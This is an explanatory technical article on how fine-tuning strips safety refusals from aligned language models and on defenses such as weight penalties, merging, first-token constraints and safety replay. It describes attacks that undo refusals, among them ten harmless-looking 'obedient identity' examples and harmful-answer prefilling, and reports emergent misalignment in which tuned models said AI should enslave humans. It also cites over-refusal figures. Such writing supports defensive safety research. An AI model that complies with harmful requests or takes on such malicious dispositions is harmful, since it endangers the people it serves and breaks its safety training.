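# Defenses against the loss of safety in fine-tuning: which assume forgetting and which assume learned compliance

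## Two explanations of lost refusals, and what it means for a defense to assume one

A large language model is trained in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text enables it to continue almost any passage, including one that gives instructions for a crime. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. Part of this work is safety training, in which the model learns to give refusals, which are answers that decline requests for things like malware or help with fraud. The aligned model is the model after safety training and before any further training.

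In fine-tuning, an organization such as a school, hospital or law firm takes an aligned model and trains it further on its own examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the organization wants. Training changes the model's weights θ by Δθ to make those answers more probable, minimizing the sum of −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ) over all examples. Refusals affect this sum only if some of the examples contain them, and nothing else in the standard procedure preserves the safety training.

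### The finding of 2023

Training on openly harmful examples can strip a model of its refusals, as one might expect. More surprisingly, ordinary data can weaken them too. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The models then received 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. One pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of general instructions and answers, raised the share of answers scored 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches, which make the training steps bigger and less steady, generally raised the share more.

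In 2023, Qi and colleagues named two possible causes without choosing between them. The model may forget its alignment, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one reduces the other. Researchers have since proposed many more specific mechanisms, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts by where they place the weakness. Some place it in the model, where safety training may affect only the first few words of an answer, depend on a sparse set of weights, or be outweighed by pretraining. Others place it in the fine-tuning data, whose content or similarity to the alignment data can override the safety training. This division roughly matches the two causes that Qi and colleagues named.

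### The forgetting account

On the forgetting account, fine-tuning damages refusal as a side effect of learning something else. In a typical case, a company that wants a mathematics tutor trains an aligned model on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems with worked solutions. The problems contain nothing about obedience, crime or refusing. If the tutor then answers harmful requests that the aligned model would have declined, the natural explanation is that learning mathematics damaged refusal as a side effect.

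*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports such a loss in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on GSM8K, sentiment classification or code. It explicitly treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting and takes its remedies from research on that problem. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the same diagnosis in its title. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports similar damage in a model that had learned to answer 79% of a set of medical questions correctly. The model also answered 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the test set.

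The idea is older than language models. When a neural network learns one task and then another, it often loses the first, an effect that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, brought it to safety with an experiment on order. They took the pretrained Llama-2 7B, without its chat and safety training, and gave it a capability task and a safety task one after the other. The capability tasks were science and commonsense questions. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without social stereotypes, and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. Every task had the same number of examples, and every pair ran in both orders. For a first task A and a second task B they defined

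Forgetting = Acc_A(θ_A) − Acc_A(θ_AB),

where Acc_A is accuracy on task A, θ_A stands for the weights after task A alone, and θ_AB for the weights after A and then B.

Safety tasks tended to lose more accuracy than other tasks when they were trained first. Accuracy on the stereotype task fell by 43 points, from about 98% to 55%, when science questions followed it; in the opposite order, accuracy on the science questions fell by 1 point. The toxicity task lost 38 points when one set of commonsense questions followed it but only 4 with another set, and the dialogue task never lost more than 5. Large losses were not limited to safety tasks, since one commonsense task lost 17 points when the stereotype task followed it.

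Their explanation concerns the shape of the loss function. At the end of training on task A, its loss L_A lies near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero and the curvature decides what any further change will do:

L_A(θ_AB) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖².

Here Δθ is the change that task B makes to the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A, and ρ(H) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how steeply the loss rises in the sharpest direction. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much sharper minima than the capability tasks, and across the six tasks sharpness accounted for most of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.85). In the inequality, as in the forgetting account, the content of the new data matters only through how far and in which direction it moves the weights.

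Retraining on as little as 5% of the safety task's data nearly restored the original accuracy, which suggests that the intervening training had not erased much. But none of these scores measured refusals. Ung and colleagues deliberately avoided the chat version of the model because refusals would have interfered with their accuracy figures. Their study shows that safety-related skills are fragile under later training, but not whether refusals are lost in the same way.

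A more recent result also suggests that the loss of safety is a side effect of learning the task. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) changed how much of the training loss falls on the facts in an example and how much on the standard wording around them. Shifting that balance steadily changed how far the safety guardrails eroded, even though task accuracy stayed matched.

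The tutor example is less simple than it seems, however. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on GSM8K and picked the version of each that solved the most problems. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.4% to 11.2% in a Llama model with one billion parameters and from 5.1% to 6.9% in one with eight billion. It barely changed in the larger of two Qwen models and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in the smaller one. Across their tasks, safety tended to worsen in the first one or two passes through the data and improve afterwards. They have no explanation for the recovery, and it can't be explained by assuming that more training on unrelated material simply does more damage.

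### The learned-compliance account

According to the learned-compliance account, the fine-tuning data teach the model a new disposition, such as obedience or malice, that displaces refusal. In a typical case, a business wants an assistant that never argues with customers, so it writes examples in which the model presents itself as perfectly obedient and cheerfully carries out harmless requests.

Qi and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this with ten hand-written examples. None contained harmful content, and no moderation tool they tried, including their own GPT-4 judge, flagged any of them. After ten passes over the examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the top harmfulness score to 87.3% of the test instructions, up from 0%. Llama-2 reached 72.1% after five passes. The obedient persona's instruction was also present at test time, but it had failed to break either model before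 fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which has thousands of examples, increased harmfulness much less. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed, but it is hard to see why ten short, harmless examples would do so much more collateral damage than a large general dataset. The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the learned-compliance account outright. It holds that harmful data, and harmless data that weaken safety, both teach the model to comply where it used to refuse, and differ only in the requests on which the model learns this. Wang and colleagues trained three aligned models to give ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. The models then complied more often with harmful requests that were not in the training data. Ordinary harmless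 data weakened safety only modestly in the same experiments, and the paper adds that some supposedly harmless datasets contain examples that content moderation flags. Part of what looks like forgetting may therefore be compliance learned from a small number of examples that nobody noticed. The account also fits the finding in *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that fine-tuned models still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones internally while becoming more willing to comply.

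### Emergent misalignment

Models that turn malicious without becoming especially obedient also support the learned-compliance account. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrowly bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first reported it in February 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

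Forgetting explains this poorly. A model that had merely lost its safety training should refuse fewer harmful requests, but the models trained to write insecure code typically still refused explicit ones. Models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the broader misalignment. The effect also depended on the apparent purpose of the examples. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, training on the same code produced no similar misalignment. The models seem to learn from what the examples imply about the character of the assistant writing them.

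Giordani (2025) disagrees, concluding in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code creates nothing new but wears away the alignment, letting older behavior return. The study compared three versions of one Qwen coding model: the pretrained base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after training on insecure code. On a sample harmful answer, the model trained on insecure code assigned probabilities much like those of the base model, while the aligned model assigned lower ones.

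Betley and colleagues have since found evidence against this. They trained the same base model, which had no safety training to lose, on either secure or insecure code, and only the insecure code produced misaligned answers at a high rate. One weakness of the test is that the base model answered every question with code, so the questions had to be posed as programming tasks, where insecure code is hard to tell apart from malicious content. Even so, erosion cannot explain a difference between two models that never had any alignment. Giordani's own measurements are also hard to explain by erosion. Training on the same code changed the aligned model's weights in different and often opposing directions depending on whether the request gave an educational purpose, as one would expect if the model were learning something about intent.

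The learned-compliance account therefore has to cover malice as well as obedience. A model that has learned to obey refuses fewer harmful requests, but one that has learned malice can still refuse most of them while giving malicious answers to innocent questions. A test made only of harmful requests will miss those answers.

### What a defense assumes

A defense is a change to the data, the training or the finished model that aims to keep fine-tuning from undoing safety. A defense assumes an account if, according to its rationale, it works only when that account of the cause is correct. Designers often leave this assumption unstated, but readers can identify it by asking what the defense protects, whether it lets the model learn whatever the new data contain, and what it would do if the other account were true.

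A penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the aligned one protects the old behavior but treats the new data as safe, because it applies in the same way whatever an example contains. This should interfere little with training the mathematics tutor, since a model can learn to solve word problems without giving up refusals. For the obedient assistant, the penalty and the data push the same behavior in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which is stronger. A filter that removes suspicious training examples treats the data as a possible source of harm. If the examples teach obedience, there is something for the filter to find. If refusals fade only because the weights move, every example contributes a little, and removing a few changes little. The two explanations may turn out to describe one process, but a designer still has to decide whether to protect the old behavior or screen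 the new data.

What a defense assumes is a separate matter from what it achieves. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, into three kinds of fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The remedy suits forgetting best, since it reminds the model of what it knew. It helped in every case:

| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples added | Top-scored harmful answers, without and with them |
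|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 91.8% → 23.0% |
| 10 obedient-identity examples | 10 | 87.3% → 13.0% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 31.8% → 22.1% |

Adding safety examples helped most with the obedient identity, where forgetting is the less plausible cause. This is partly because safety examples made up half of the mixture there but only a small fraction of it with Alpaca. The model never became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. A defense can therefore work even where its reasoning doesn't predict that it will, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. Output filters outside the model, which check an answer before the user sees it, assume neither explanation.

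### How researchers measure the loss

Studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. In fine-tuning studies, the "attack" is often just the plain request. Some studies, including one by Wang and colleagues, count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Judged harmfulness is a stricter measure, in which a second model labels the answer safe or unsafe, or scores it on a scale. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate is the remainder. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

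These measures can give very different results for the same text. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators from published studies to the same answers. For 520 answers from one Llama-3 model, the ASR was 1.9% with one evaluator, 7.7% with another and 5.0% with a human annotator. Some evaluators counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, while others counted only text that could plausibly cause harm. The ASR also depended on the cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only the top score did. Qi and colleagues counted only the top score, so their 2023 percentages are lower than they would have been with a looser cutoff.

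Fine-tuning makes the disagreement worse, because it changes how a model writes as well as what it is willing to write. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models tuned on Alpaca for both harmfulness and compliance. Compliance was generally higher, since a model can engage with a harmful request and still give a safe answer, for example by explaining the risks. In the smallest model the two scores often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth training pass, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall, so a researcher measuring only harmfulness would have reported that safety was recovering, and one measuring only compliance that it was getting worse. The choice of test questions could also reverse a finding. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama model was safer than the aligned model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

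Some apparent harm is only broken output. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, the models began to answer safety questions with a single letter, and the automated judge labeled many of those letters unsafe. One Qwen model reached a harmfulness rate of 48.7% after training on such data. Fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and a defense that reduces this damage has not necessarily preserved any refusals.

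Over-refusal has to be measured separately because a model can lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, an Indian model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones, while a Qwen model stayed below 1% on both. Defenses can increase over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning made models reject harmless queries.

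## Penalties for moving away from the aligned model

If refusals fade because fine-tuning moves the model, the direct remedy is to make movement costly. A penalty method adds a second term to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀).

Here L_user is the ordinary loss on the user's examples, θ₀ is the weights of the aligned model, D measures how far the tuned model has moved from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods measure D in the weights, others in the model's internal activations or output probabilities. The inputs used to compute D matter just as much. A file of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so a penalty computed only on that file does not directly measure changes in refusals.

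### Holding the weights still

The simplest choice is D = ‖θ − θ₀‖², which charges the same price for moving any weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried it on a small network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. The network kept much of its skill on the first task but couldn't learn the second properly, because the penalty also protected weights that the first task hardly used. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), charges more for the weights that matter:

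L(θ) = L_user(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that are more important to earlier tasks. With EWC, the network learned the later tasks and could still perform the earlier ones.

The stiffness Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines for weight i as

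Fᵢ = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² ], evaluated at θ = θ₀,

where x is an input from the old task and y an output drawn from the old model's own probabilities. For a language model, the developer takes a prompt from the safety data, samples an answer from the aligned model, and calculates how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the log-probability of that answer. Squaring this number and averaging over many prompts gives Fᵢ.

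Near a minimum of the old loss, F equals the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. EWC keeps only the diagonal of F, so with λ = 1 the penalty roughly estimates how much the old loss will rise. The term EWC adds to the training loss is therefore a simplified form of the expression Ung and colleagues used to explain forgetting.

*Unforgotten Safety* applies EWC to language models by setting θ₀ to the weights after safety training. The developer needs the safety prompts only once, before fine-tuning, and then stores one number per weight. The penalty thus brings information about refusals into a training run that may contain no harmful prompts.

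The estimate of F can be poor. Van de Ven compared five ways to calculate it on an image benchmark split into five successive tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 84.9% with an exact calculation, and between 83.3% and 83.8% with the usual shortcuts. An exact calculation on only 500 old examples still gave 84.6%. On an easier benchmark, the shortcut that van de Ven believes to be the most common needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. So if EWC fails to preserve refusals, the cause may be a poor estimate of F or a badly chosen λ rather than a wrong theory of why refusals disappear.

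### Holding features or outputs still

Distance between weights is an indirect measure of behavior. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that two sets of weights can be far apart and still produce similar outputs. Other penalties therefore compare what the aligned and fine-tuned models compute from the same input.

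The oldest of these methods is learning without forgetting, which Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed for image classifiers. They first ran the old network on every image of the new task and recorded the probabilities yᵢ that it gave to the old labels. Training then added a distillation loss, which rewards a model for matching another model's outputs:

L_old = −Σᵢ y′ᵢ log ŷ′ᵢ, with y′ᵢ = yᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ yⱼ^(1/T).

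The current network's probabilities ŷᵢ go through the same transformation, and setting T = 2 gives small probabilities more influence. The version in *Unforgotten Safety* matches an internal feature instead. This is the last hidden state h, the vector from which a language model calculates the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word):

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + β E_x ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖², with x drawn from the user's data.

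Mukhoti and colleagues found that preserving only the last layer's features did little to prevent forgetting in image models. Their method, LDIFS (short for ℓ₂ distance in feature space), joins activations from several layers into one long vector Φ and penalizes its movement over the N fine-tuning examples:

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + λ · (1/N) Σₙ ‖Φ_θ(xₙ) − Φ_θ₀(xₙ)‖².

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, adapted LDIFS to text by taking the activations at every fifth layer and at all token positions. They also tested the KL penalty, which compares output probabilities. At each position in a training answer it adds

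λ · D_KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀) = λ Σᵥ p_θ(v) log [p_θ(v) / p_θ₀(v)],

where v runs over every token the model could produce next. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. It takes little extra memory if the developer trains with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Switching the add-on off gives back the aligned model for the comparison.

Learning without forgetting, LDIFS and the KL penalty all use the user's own examples as inputs. Li and Hoiem acknowledged that images for a new task may poorly represent those for the old one. Mukhoti and colleagues got encouraging results when they trained an image model to classify satellite photographs, then measured how well its features still worked for eight other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 98.8% on the satellite images but lost an average of 5.7 points on the other tasks. With LDIFS, the model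 reached 98.5% and gained an average of 0.9 points on the other tasks. Its features also stayed close to the original ones on photographs of animals and traffic signs, although the penalty had used only satellite images.

Whether refusals benefit in the same way is less certain. Training on word problems doesn't move a weight that has no effect on them. The risk comes from weights that affect both word problems and refusals, where a change that barely alters the answer to a word problem may greatly alter the answer to a harmful request. EWC penalizes moving such a weight heavily because its F comes from safety prompts, while a KL penalty on word problems penalizes it only lightly. For small movements, the KL penalty is approximately (λ/2) Δθᵀ F Δθ, with F calculated from the user's prompts, so the two methods differ mainly in which prompts they use to calculate F.

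If the user's file contains a harmful request, the KL penalty compares the tuned and aligned models on that request. The aligned model would begin with a refusal, so the penalty resists a harmful opening, but it gives much less protection later in the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first words of a harmful answer and let it continue. It completed 42% of the answers harmfully when given five tokens and 56% when given 20. Keeping the tuned model close to the aligned one at these later positions therefore preserves the aligned model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

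### The price of drift

Each of these penalties is zero at the aligned model and never negative elsewhere. This builds in the assumption that the aligned model is right and that movement away from it is an accident. Kaczér and colleagues explicitly presume that the original model is aligned. That presumption can fail for harmless reasons. For example, a hospital may fine-tune a model because it refuses ordinary questions about drug doses, and the penalty then makes this fault harder to correct.

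There is good evidence that undirected changes to a model's weights can destroy refusals. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of an aligned model. At a certain noise level the model lost its safety, while its score on general instructions declined only slowly. Random noise can't teach a model to comply, so this loss must be a side effect of changing the weights. The content of real data still matters. In the same study, 50,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of instructions and answers, left the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.2%, while a similar number from Alpaca raised it to 18.5%.

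A model with a single weight shows what a penalty does when the movement is not an accident. Let the aligned value be 0 and let the user's examples fit best at 1. The user loss is ½k(θ − 1)², where k measures how hard the data press for the change, and the EWC penalty is ½λFθ². Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

k(θ − 1) + λFθ = 0, and therefore θ* = k / (k + λF).

With λF = 9, the weight moves to 0.1 when k = 1, to 0.5 when k = 9 and to 0.9 when k = 81. The penalty discourages drift but doesn't limit it, so data that pull strongly enough can still move the weight far from its aligned value.

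On the forgetting account, the weights that matter for refusals have a large F, and training on word problems pushes them only slightly. They therefore stay near their values in the aligned model, while the model learns the mathematics by changing less protected weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a large network has many equally good settings for a new task, one of which probably lies near the old solution. Examples of harmful compliance, however, push directly on the protected weights. *Unforgotten Safety* notes that poisoned data involve a conflict with earlier training as well as forgetting.

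A developer can respond by raising λ, but holding the weight at 0.1 when k = 81 requires raising λF from 9 to 729. Another weight, which the mathematics needs and which has the same F but k = 9, would then move to 0.012 instead of 0.5. The formula does not distinguish a useful change from a dangerous one of the same size.

### Averaging and merging weights

Two related methods leave the loss alone and act on the weights directly. Kim and colleagues argue that much of the reported damage comes from rough training, with steps that are too large or too noisy. Besides tuning the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, they kept a running average of the weights during fine-tuning:

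θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ,

where θₜ stands for the weights after step t and η for the strength of the averaging. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on two ordinary collections and on the ten obedient-identity examples from 2023, and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack:

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, best settings | ASR, weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
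| Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Obedient identity | 45.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Averaging did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to general instructions from 1 to 10, the averaged model scored 4.33 after Dolly, compared with 4.46 for ordinary training, and it scored higher than ordinary training on the other two datasets. A uniform penalty on the weights did much worse. It lowered the ASR only to 14.4% on Dolly, left it unchanged on Alpaca, and reduced the MT-Bench score on both. Stronger averaging, with η = 0.4, lowered the ASR after Dolly to zero but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29.

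Kim and colleagues credit the average with retaining safety information from the original model, but the formula gives this explanation little support. After t steps, the aligned weights' direct share of the average is ηᵗ. At η = 0.25, the best compromise among the strengths they compared, that share is about one part in a million after ten steps. Gentler training is a more likely explanation, since better settings alone achieved most of the reduction.

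The zeros for the obedient identity are striking because that identity is the standard case of learned compliance. But the study doesn't report whether the model took on the obedient persona. With only ten examples and small steps, training may have ended before the model learned much.

Merging takes place after fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a model in the usual way and then mixed its weights with those of the aligned model:

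θ_merged = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ_tuned,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the tuned model. The method needs no safety data, which is an advantage because developers rarely release the data they used for alignment. Farn and colleagues tried it on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models after training for reasoning, medical dialogue, programming and the use of software tools. They chose α by performance on the new task. Merging often brought the ASR close to that of the aligned model while maintaining or improving task performance, and it restored much of the ability to follow detailed instructions that fine-tuning had damaged. Weight decay, which with LoRA pulls the trained add-on toward zero and so the model toward its aligned state, helped only slightly.

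Unlike a penalty, merging reverses the same fraction of a change however strongly the data push for it. In the one-weight example without a penalty, training moves the weight to 1 whether k is 1 or 81, and a merge with α = 0.5 brings it back to 0.5 in both cases. Half of the change remains, and if the change was toward obedience, that may or may not be enough to break refusals. Farn and colleagues describe the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting. They tested only harmless data and left open whether merging works when the data contain harmful content.

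### Constraining the first tokens

A penalty would restrict fine-tuning less if it applied only to the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. According to Qi, Panda and colleagues, these are mostly the first few tokens of an answer. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. That share fell to 2% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also found that the aligned and pretrained models differ most in their probabilities for the first tokens.

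This suggests how harmless data can weaken safety. Aligned models often open a helpful answer with a stock phrase, whereas the answers in a typical fine-tuning dataset start directly with the content. This mismatch causes large updates at the first token positions, where refusals also begin. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, but reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

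Their defense replaces the ordinary loss on each of the user's examples with

L(θ) = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [ p_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) / p_θ₀(yₜ | x, y_<t) ] ),

where yₜ is the token at position t of the answer, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The effect is easiest to follow through the gradient. Each token contributes its usual gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + r^βₜ), where r is the ratio of its probability in the tuned model to its probability in the aligned one. At the start r = 1 and the factor is 1, as in ordinary training. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the factor is 0.02 if β = 2 but still 0.89 if β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model can keep learning the body of an answer after its opening has almost stopped changing.

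They tested the method on 100 harmful examples and on an obedient-identity set that they extended from ten examples to 100. The constrained runs began with ten steps at a reduced learning rate, and they tested the effect of this separately. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with its accuracy on GSM8K after separate training on that dataset. Its GSM8K accuracy before fine-tuning was 25.5%.

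| Training method | ASR after harmful examples | ASR after obedient identity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary with gentle start | 89.4% | 44.8% | 41.6% |
| All tokens, β = 0.1 | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| All tokens, β = 0.5 | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| All tokens, β = 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Mainly the first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

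The gentle start helps distinguish the two explanations of lost refusals. Used alone, it reduced the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on conversation summaries, and from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on database queries. It therefore prevented most of the damage from these harmless tasks, as we would expect if that damage were a side effect. But training on the obedient identity still produced an ASR of 44.8%, and training on harmful examples did as much damage as before, so a constraint was needed in those two cases.

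The constraint also depended on the gentle start. Without the gentle start, the obedient identity reached an ASR of 69.6% even with the first tokens constrained. This happens because the factor equals 1 until the model has moved, so a few large early steps can break the alignment before the constraint takes effect. The penalties described earlier share this weakness, since their slope is zero at the aligned model.

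### Why a penalty can stop obedience, and what it costs

The first-token constraint cut the ASR after identity training by about nine tenths, although it does not identify obedience. It had a similar effect in a Gemma model, where the ASR fell from 83.6% to 9.1%. One reason is that a disposition can do harm only through the model's outputs, and the constraint limits how far those outputs can change, whether fine-tuning gave the model a new character or changed it by accident. The defense also suits the obedient-identity data especially well, because those data train the model to open every answer with an affirmative phrase, and the constraint restricts the opening of an answer most.

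Another reason is that the obedient examples contain only harmless requests. A model could fit all of them and still refuse to help with a crime, so fitting them does not require the additional movement that makes it obey harmful requests too. A penalty can discourage that movement while still letting the model learn the examples. But a model that fits harmful examples has to comply with harmful requests, so a penalty that keeps the ASR low after training on them does so mainly by preventing the model from learning its data.

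Strongly constraining every token also interferes with ordinary learning. With β = 2 throughout, the obedient identity attack had a success rate of only 3.4%, but a model trained on GSM8K could solve just 2.1% of the problems, far fewer than before training. Limiting the strong constraint to the first tokens reduced the accuracy loss to about four points in Llama and to nothing measurable in Gemma. But a model trained to write insecure code can begin its answer innocently and put the harmful part much later, where β = 0.1 barely constrains it. The KL penalty covers the whole answer, and Kaczér and colleagues found that it suppresses emergent misalignment, but it also kept their models from properly learning a harmless arithmetic task whose correct answers differed from the original model's.

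## Replaying safety examples during fine-tuning

Replay puts harmful requests back into the training run, unlike a penalty computed only on the user's data. The developer keeps a small set of safety examples, called the buffer, and shuffles it into the user's data, so the model trains on a few requests it should decline among thousands of ordinary ones. The technique comes from research on forgetting. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) were surprised to find that mixing old examples with new ones consistently beat more elaborate methods on their image benchmarks.

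### Two ways to use the same examples

Most entries in a safety buffer pair a harmful request with a refusal. Some buffers also include harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything that sounds dangerous.

Training can use an entry in two ways. The first treats the stored answer like any other training example and makes it more probable. The second compares scores, the numbers that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The developer runs the aligned model over each stored example once, saves its scores, and then penalizes the tuned model for giving different ones. The combined loss is

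L(θ) = L_user(θ) + β · E_B[ −log p_θ(y | x) ] + α · E_B[ mean (z_θ − z_θ₀)² ],

where B is the buffer, z_θ and z_θ₀ are the scores of the tuned and aligned models along the stored answer, and the mean runs over all positions and all tokens in the vocabulary. With α = 0, this is ordinary mixing of safety data, or experience replay. With β = 0, it is dark experience replay, which carries only the aligned model's scores. Buzzega and colleagues proposed both dark experience replay and the version that keeps both terms.

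The two terms push the model differently from the very first step. For the score of token v at one position, their derivatives are

- supplied answers: p_θ(v) − 1 if v is the next token of the stored answer, and p_θ(v) otherwise;
- score matching: a positive constant times z_θ(v) − z_θ₀(v).

Suppose the aligned model gives the first word of a stored refusal a probability of 0.7. When fine-tuning begins, the tuned and aligned models are still identical, so score matching has no effect. Training on the stored refusal as the correct answer already raises that word's score, with a gradient of magnitude 0.3, and continues to raise it until the probability is close to 1.

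Score matching therefore assumes forgetting. Its target is the aligned model's own behavior, and Buzzega and colleagues describe the aim as making the network mimic its original responses. It may also resist learned compliance, because it directly measures changes on harmful requests, but at best it restores the model's behavior from before fine-tuning. Training on supplied answers doesn't assume forgetting, because it teaches refusal whether the model lost its refusals as a side effect, learned to comply, or never refused in the first place.

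Other methods also use the aligned model as a teacher. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a repair for models that fine-tuning has already made unsafe. On harmful requests, the repaired model learns to match the output probabilities of the original aligned model. On ordinary task inputs, it learns to match the unsafe model, which has the skill the user wanted.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) combine several defenses for models fine-tuned on one task after another. One is a KL penalty, computed on 500 safety examples, that keeps the model close to its state before the current task. Because that reference state changes with each task, small losses of safety could still add up over a long sequence. After each task, they test the model on 200 harmful requests, and if its refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%, they train it for 200 steps on a mixture of safety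 and task data. Their models needed this extra replay in only three of 15 rounds.

### Refusals as new lessons

Training on examples of safe answers can make a model safer even when it has no safety training to lose. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took harmful questions that people had written to test an Anthropic model and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe answers, most of which were refusals.

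Without the safety examples, 44 of 50 hand-checked answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000, while scores on general benchmarks held steady. Models that had learned to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions.

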